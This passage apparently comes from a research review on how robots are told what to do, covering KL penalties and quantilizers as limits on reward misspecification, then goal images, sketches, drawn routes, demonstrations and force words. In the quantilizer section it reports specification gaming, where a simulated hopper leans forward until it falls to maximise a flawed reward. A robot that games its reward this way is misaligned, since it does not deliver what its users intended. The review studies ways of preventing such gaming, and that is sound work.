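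where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every motion in S scored the same, they would all keep their relative probabilities, and the acceptable share of S would stay as it was under the prior. The penalty is less protective when unacceptable motions score higher. In the example with two routes, the short one has an average reward of 0.9 and the detour 0.6, which gives these results:

| β | Share of attempts over the keyboard | Success rate |
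| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.3% | 60% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 65% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 84% |
| No penalty | 100% | 90% |

A strong penalty protects the keyboard but eliminates nearly all the improvement. Li, Zuo and colleagues left the penalty out of their training, partly to save memory and partly because it might prevent the policy from exploring new behaviour. The pushing robot is an example of such behaviour.

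The penalty is also the same for good and bad departures of equal size. In the drawer experiments, training with Robometer increased wrong-drawer failures, yet the resulting policies ended up about as far from the original policy as those trained with rewards that didn't increase such failures. And because relative entropy is an average, large changes in the probability of rare events barely affect it. Raising the probability of a disastrous motion from one in a million to one in a thousand adds less than 0.01 bits.

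### Quantilizers

In *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced a method by its researcher Jessica Taylor that limits such increases directly. The method, called a quantilizer, ranks the motions in a trusted distribution by reward and picks one at random from the top fraction q. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) uses human demonstrations as the trusted distribution.

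With q at 0.1, the quantilizer chooses from the top tenth, so no motion can become more than ten times as probable as it was. In general,

Q(a) ≤ π₀(a) / q

Let c(a) be the cost of whatever the reward leaves out, and suppose it is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all motions gives

E_Q[c] ≤ E_π₀[c] / q

A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of demonstrated motions, ranked by reward, so the expected hidden harm is at most 1/q times what it was in the demonstrations. Suppose 10 of 1,000 demonstrated trips pass over a keyboard and the reward is speed. With q at 0.1, the quantilizer picks at random from the 100 fastest trips. Even if all ten keyboard trips are among them, it passes over the keyboard only 10 percent of the time, whereas a robot that always picks the fastest trip might do so every time.

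Carey points out that when the possible actions form a continuum, each exact action has zero probability in the demonstrations. The bound therefore gives no guarantee for a method that always outputs one best action, even if its score includes a bonus for resembling the demonstrations, so a quantilizer has to keep choosing at random from a region of motions.

The bound also weakens if the robot chooses again for every action chunk. Over ten chunks with q at 0.5, the probability of a particular sequence can grow by a factor of 2^10, or 1,024. Ranking whole trips avoids this, but then the robot can't choose again when something unexpected happens. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm for problems with a finite number of states.

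Carey tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, including one with a hopping robot. The robot was meant to move forward without falling, but the reward measured how far it leaned forward. A reinforcement learner leaned so far that it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the reinforcement learners in all three environments. On the hopping task, the quantilizer that used only the top 1 percent of demonstrations also clearly beat plain imitation, while those that used larger fractions did about as well. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two environments. One of these was a pinball game, the only case that had a theoretical guarantee. Carey notes that training a network on a sample of demonstrations only approximates the quantilizer in the theorem.

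### Bad habits and limited improvement

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. If demonstrators carry coffee over keyboards half the time, staying close to their behaviour does not prevent it, and a quantilizer with q at 0.1 gives a useless bound, because ten times that rate exceeds 1. The SafeStage results suggest that current policies can be poor priors when a scene contains an unusual hazard.

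The other objection is that these methods also hold back good behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that optimising less strongly significantly reduces performance and is unlikely to be a cost-effective safety measure. In robotics, the loss could be large. Li, Zuo and colleagues gave a policy one demonstration per task on LIBERO, and reinforcement learning raised its average success rate from 48.9 to 96.9 percent. A strong penalty for leaving the prior might have prevented much of that gain.

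The best reply is that the reward and the prior can cover different mistakes. *When to use quantilization* argues that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures, but shouldn't leave out those they often commit themselves. If people often carry cups over keyboards, developers will see it in the recordings and can penalize it. The prior then only has to guard against mistakes that demonstrators rarely make, which developers are also most likely to overlook.

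Developers can also let the policy improve in stages. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot can reliably benefit a person who keeps updating its reward to cover the attributes that matter most at the time. For this to work, the robot must not waste resources and must change the world slowly enough for the person to react. In the example with promptness and care, a person who checked at x = 5 would stop rewarding promptness. For a robot in simulation, the equivalent is to pause training, watch how the robot moves, and make the current policy the new prior only if those motions are acceptable.

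Developers can do some of this checking before training. Luo, Xu and colleagues score runs of the initial policy to see whether an unwanted outcome scores higher than the outcomes it could replace, and their predictions were right in all nine of their studies. For the coffee, developers could compare the scores of routes over the keyboard with those of routes round the laptop. They would have to think of the keyboard first, but not decide how many degrees of tilt to allow.

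## Adding sketches, images and demonstrations to words

Several groups of roboticists combine words with pictures, drawings and demonstrations, which convey positions and movements without anyone having to put them into numbers. Each of these channels settles something that the sentence about the coffee leaves open, and each also tends to settle things that nobody meant to specify:

| Channel | What it settles | What it leaves open | What it may settle by accident |
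| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photograph of the finished scene | Where every visible object ends up | Path, speed, force, anything out of view | The position of a pen beside the mug |
| Sketch of the finished scene | The rough layout of the objects drawn | Exact distances, path, speed, force | Errors of perspective |
| Path drawn on a photograph | The route as the camera sees it | Height, tilt, speed, force | Wobbles of the drawing hand |
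| Demonstration | One complete movement | Which parts of it matter | The demonstrator's habits |

### Goal images

A goal image is a picture of how the scene should look when the robot has finished. For the coffee, it might show the mug 12 centimetres from the laptop with the handle to the right. It shows the position of a nearby pen just as exactly, without marking the pen as irrelevant. If somebody has since moved the pen, a robot that takes the picture literally should move it back.

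A goal image can also specify too little. Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Rearrangement* that objects outside the picture could be anywhere, and that a picture may not be able to show that one object should be inside another. They define a task by a set of acceptable final states, but a photograph shows only one of them. It doesn't show how far a mug could move and still be acceptable, whereas the phrase "next to" covers the whole set, though vaguely.

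Someone also has to produce the picture. Cui, Niekum and colleagues (2022) note in *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* that this often means doing the task by hand first, "defeating the purpose of having autonomous robots". *JEPA-WAM* (2026) avoids the problem by generating goal pictures from the instruction, much as π0.7 does with its subgoal images. But the mug's exact position in such a picture comes from the image generator, so the policy gets a more precise target but no more information about what the user wants.

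### Sketching the result

Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *RT-Sketch*, tried hand-drawn sketches as a compromise between vague sentences and overly detailed photographs. They had about 80,000 demonstrations from the RT-1 project but no sketches to go with them, so they produced the sketches automatically:

1. They drew 500 final scenes by hand. With these and a public collection of line drawings, they trained a network to turn photographs into line drawings.
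2. They took the last camera image of each demonstration as its goal, and the network redrew it as a sketch.
3. They removed the language input from RT-1 and trained the policy to choose commands from the goal picture and the six latest camera images.
4. During training, they switched at random between plain sketches, coloured sketches, edge-detected images and the original photographs, so that the policy would accept drawings with different amounts of detail.

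They compared this policy with the original RT-1, which takes sentences, and with a version trained only on goal photographs. The table gives the typical distance, in pixels, between where the objects ended up and where they should have been:

| Test | Words | Sketch | Photograph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move one object near another | 5.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Stand a can or bottle upright | 7.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
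| Move one object near another, with extra objects in the scene | – | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Follow a goal that is ambiguous in words | 8.0 | 4.5 | – |

The photograph policy often kept picking objects up and putting them down again to match the picture exactly, including positions that did not matter to the task. It did so in 33 percent of ordinary "move near" runs and 67 percent of those with extra objects, compared with 6 and 13 percent for the sketch policy.

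In the upright task, both picture policies tended to put the can in the right place but leave it lying down. RT-1 did stand it up, though in a less accurate position. The pictures failed to convey that the can had to be standing, because a can lying in the right place closely resembles the goal picture. The word "upright" states that requirement directly.

Some of the advantage over words comes from the limits of RT-1, a 2022 model. It couldn't follow "complete the rainbow", which a current model probably could. But when there are several oranges, "move apple near orange" doesn't specify which one, and no language model can resolve that from the words alone.

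The sketches in the main comparison also had an advantage, because the person drawing them traced a photograph of the finished scene, which a user in a kitchen would not have. For freehand sketches, drawn with the photograph in view, the error on "move near" was 7.2 pixels, higher than the 5.4 for words, although this test had only five trials.

### Drawing the route

An arrow can show the mug's route around the keyboard, which a sketch of the result leaves out. *Robotic Visual Instruction* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) has the user draw on a photograph of the scene. An arrow shows where to move an object and by what route, a circle marks a place to grasp or press, and colours give the order of the steps. A vision-language model interprets the drawing and writes a short program. A separate detector finds the arrow's start, bends and end. A depth camera converts these into points in space,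 and the arm moves through them.

Over eight real tasks with ten trials each, the drawing system succeeded 87.5 percent of the time, while the better of two systems that took sentences reached 45 percent. On a task that required following a particular path, the drawing system succeeded in seven of ten trials and the sentence systems in none. However, the sentence systems also had to find objects by name, while the drawing system's detector only had to find brightly coloured arrows and circles. The overall gap therefore reflects differences in perception as well as in the form of instruction.

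A line drawn on an image also lacks depth, because each point on it matches a whole line of points in space. Suppose a camera looks straight down from one metre above a desk. A mug on the desk 20 centimetres from the centre of the view appears in the same place as a mug 14 centimetres from the centre and 30 centimetres above the desk, because 20/100 = 14/70.

*Cross-Modal Instructions for Robot Motion Generation* (Barron, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses two cameras to recover the depth that a flat drawing lacks. A user draws and writes on one picture of an example scene. A large model then draws a matching path on two views of a new scene, with a smaller model locating the important points exactly. Software converts the two drawings into a 3D path by finding where the lines of sight from the cameras meet. With one annotated example per task, the system succeeded in 80 percent of runs on average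 across eight simulated tasks, but in only 25 percent when fitting a block over a peg, which needs more precision than a rough drawing provides.

Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues (2025), in *L2D2*, fill the gap with physical demonstrations instead. They note that a drawing loses height and can't show how objects respond, because the user can't move the objects in a photograph. In their example, a robot might learn from drawings to reach a bowl of cereal but not how to turn the spoon. The user then takes hold of the arm and corrects that part. For some tasks, drawings may be nearly enough to start with. Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Sketch-to-Skill*, turned drawn paths into initial demonstrations, which the robot then improved on by trial and error. The robot reached about 96 percent of the performance of one that started from remote-controlled demonstrations.

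### Marks between the words and the motion

The robot can also draw the sketch itself. In Tan, Co and colleagues' *Action-Sketcher* (2026), a model reads the instruction, decides on the next step and draws points, boxes and arrows on the camera image. The same model then generates the motion with the marked image as an input. To pour tea, it might mark the pot's handle and spout and draw an arrow from the spout to the cup.

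On a block-stacking task, the system succeeded 34.5 percent of the time with the marks and 9.8 percent without them. Wrong marks caused 61 percent of its failures, but a person can see a wrong mark before the robot moves. When a supervisor could pause the robot and edit the drawing, the share of steps completed rose from 52 to 75 percent for tidying a table and from 27.6 to 44 percent for pouring tea. The drawing leaves out some magnitudes, though. A rotation arrow gives an axis and a direction but no angle, so it doesn't show how far to tip the teapot.

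Ordinary VLAs don't reliably follow visual cues. In *LIBERO-VIFO*, Qian, Yan and colleagues (2026) added arrows, signs, written notes and other cues to the camera images of seven VLAs and told them to follow the cue. The best model completed 61.2 percent of the tasks and the worst completed none, although all seven exceeded 95 percent with normal instructions. Even 61.2 percent may overstate how well the best model follows cues, because most LIBERO scenes reveal the task without them. With the cue but no instruction, the worst model completed 59.8 percent of tasks, though it had shown almost no understanding of the cues when questioned about them.

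When the instruction and the cue specified different tasks, no model completed the cue's task. This is reassuring, since a stranger could leave a misleading sign where the robot can see it, but Qian and colleagues caution that the result may be due to the models' poor understanding of cues. *MolmoB0T* (2026) makes a smaller addition to the instruction by letting the user mark the intended object with a single point in the picture. This could show which of two mugs the user means without a clarifying question.

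### One demonstration, many explanations

A demonstration contains every quantity that the robot records, but doesn't show which ones matter. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) studies this problem with a robot arm that carries a coffee mug across a table, near a laptop and a person. If the demonstrator moves the mug along a curve, they may want to avoid the laptop, stay close to the person, or simply follow a curved path. Each explanation corresponds to a different reward function, and the demonstration fits them all.

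Inverse reinforcement learning (the "IRL" in the title) works backwards from movements to a reward that would explain them. Hwang and colleagues add a sentence such as "Stay away from the laptop" and use it to narrow the choice:

1. The system describes each moment of the movement with 19 numbers: three for the hand's position, nine for its orientation, three each for the positions of the person and the laptop, and one for the height of the table.
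2. A language model reads the sentence and a description of the 19 numbers. It outputs a mask, with a 1 for each number that matters and a 0 for each that doesn't. Here the positions of the hand and the laptop get six 1s, and the other 13 numbers get 0s.
3. A network learns a reward r(s | ℓ) for each state s, given the instruction ℓ. Training makes the demonstrated movements score highly compared with the alternatives.
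4. Training also adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises any change in the reward.
5. The robot chooses the candidate movement with the highest total reward.

The penalty in step 4 is

L_mask = Σ (1 − m_j) |r(s^(j) | ℓ) − r(s | ℓ)|

where m_j is the mask's entry for number j and s^(j) is the state with noise added to that number. Suppose the person happened to sit on the left in every demonstration that avoided the laptop. The network might then learn to reward distance from the person. With the penalty, it loses by doing so, because changing the person's position would change the reward.

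The mask discourages the network from using the irrelevant numbers but doesn't delete them. Hwang and colleagues also tried setting them to zero. This worked poorly with masks from the language model, probably because a single mistake in the mask can remove a number the reward depends on.

An earlier method, which gives the sentence to the reward network but uses no mask, needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to learn a reward that scored the better of two movements higher equally often. When a real robot arm used the learned reward to choose among recorded movements, the mask reduced the average shortfall from the best available choice by 44.8 percent.

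The demonstration can also clarify the instruction. If the user says only "Stay away", a language model compares the demonstrated path with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration detours around the laptop, the model completes the instruction as "Stay away from the laptop". The model made an average of 1.12 suggestions per instruction, and these included the right meaning 76.4 percent of the time. The tests covered only three objects and one preference at a time, so a crowded desk would be harder.

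### What words select and examples measure

*Masked IRL* suggests that words can select what is relevant while examples supply the magnitudes. Its simulated users cared about up to five features, such as distance from the laptop and the mug's orientation. For each feature, a user wanted more, wanted less or didn't care, which gives 3⁵ − 1 = 242 possible preferences, excluding indifference to all five. Choosing one takes just under 8 bits, which a short sentence can easily supply. A demonstrator who always passes 25 centimetres from the laptop could then supply the margin that an engineer had to choose for the barrier function.

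The simulated experiments test the first half of this idea much better than the second. The users wanted either as much distance as possible or as little as possible, so there was no preferred margin to learn. Learning how much variation is acceptable also takes several demonstrations, which reveal it because people let the irrelevant dimensions vary, as the pistol shooters did. Collecting enough of them is slow without an accompanying sentence.

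### Force and timing

Force is a more demanding test, since pictures barely show it and few people could state it in newtons. *Tacinf* (2026) approximates the force of a gripper that has closed on an object as

F ≈ K_p δ

where K_p is the gripper's stiffness and δ is how far its commanded position lies inside the object. Suppose a rigid mug is 80 millimetres wide and the stiffness is 1 newton per millimetre. Commanding an opening of 78 millimetres gives 2 newtons, and commanding 60 gives 20. In both cases the fingers stop 80 millimetres apart, so a photograph of the finished grasp would look the same.

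Words can put forces in order. *Tactile-VLA* (2025) trained a policy with touch sensing to link "softly" and "hard" to different forces on one task, then tried the words on a second task whose demonstrations had no force instructions. *Tabero* (2026) measured grip force for familiar adverbs and for some that the policy had never seen:

| System and task | Instruction | Force |
| --- | --- | --- |
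| *Tactile-VLA*, first task | "softly" | 0.51 N |
| | "hard" | 2.57 N |
| | "harder" (new word) | 2.94 N |
| *Tactile-VLA*, second task | "softly" | 4.68 N |
| | "hard" | 9.13 N |
| *Tabero* | "gently" or "softly" | 3.7 N |
| | "lightly" (new word) | 14.5 N |
| | "forcefully" (new word) | 18.1 N |
| | "firmly" or "tightly" | 32.4 N |

The forces are in the right order within every task, even for new words, but their magnitudes vary widely. "Softly" on the second *Tactile-VLA* task was nearly twice as forceful as "hard" on the first. That may be appropriate, since different objects need different forces. *Tabero*'s policy gripped about four times as hard for "lightly" as for "gently", which is harder to defend. A user who chose "lightly", the unfamiliar word, could end up with a crushed paper cup. The policy also succeeded in 52 percent of runs when told to be gentle, compared with 86 percent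 for "firmly".

These results are consistent with the word selecting one end of a range that the recordings determine. *Tacinf* builds this into its data by labelling recordings with low measured force "gently" and those with high force "firmly". *VisForce* (2026) uses pictures similarly, drawing the desired force at the fingertips on a stored image of the grasp. Without such examples, the force may depend on training alone, as in the systems *FORTH* (2026) describes, where the policy grips with whatever force was enough to earn its reward.

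Touch sensors can improve skill as well. *MLA* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a model that combines touch with three-dimensional vision and beats earlier VLAs by 12 to 24 percent on real tasks with a lot of contact. But the tests measured whether the robot finished the task, so they don't show whether a user could ask for a lighter grip.

There is less evidence about timing. An arrow has a direction but no speed, and colours show only the order of the steps. When Barron and colleagues wanted a robot to saw back and forth three times, they drew the stroke and wrote "repeat 3x" beside it, because a count is easier to write than to draw. A demonstration records speed, but a person pushing a heavy arm by hand may move more slowly than they want the robot to. The reward in *Masked IRL* couldn't learn a preferred speed because none of its 19 numbers is a velocity. The duration labels in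 π0.7 are a better approach, since they attach a measured time to each example.

### What each channel costs the user

Saying "put the coffee next to the laptop" takes about two seconds and leaves both hands free. Sketches, images and demonstrations need a screen, a camera view or contact with the robot, so they are worth the trouble only if they prevent enough mistakes.

For long or spatially complicated tasks, pictures can be quicker than words. In *ImageInThat*, Mahadevan, Mutlu and colleagues (2025) had ten people instruct a simulated kitchen robot by dragging objects in a picture or by typing. Each task took an average of 111 seconds with pictures and 364 with text. One participant compared keeping track of the objects in text to "playing a game of blindfolded chess". People left out fewer steps with pictures but made about the same number of errors overall.

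The comparison put language at a disadvantage, as Mahadevan and colleagues acknowledge. Participants had to type their instructions rather than speak them, and they had to write a separate one for each object, without the shorthand people normally use for long tasks. The study is therefore stronger evidence for using pictures to specify exact arrangements, such as an onion to the left of a particular potato, than for using them to make everyday requests.

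Demonstrations take the most work per example, because somebody has to operate the arm and then put the objects back. Users in Mehta and colleagues' study made about 20 drawings in the time they needed for 10 physical demonstrations, partly because software moved the objects in the pictures for them.

But the effort of giving each example matters less if the robot can reuse what it learns. An arrow drawn around the laptop helps with only one delivery on one desk. Hwang and colleagues tested their learned rewards with the objects in new positions, and the rewards still worked, even when learned from as few as five demonstrations per preference. Someone who has coffee at their desk every day could reasonably take a few minutes to show the robot how to carry it, then go back to giving the seven-word instruction.
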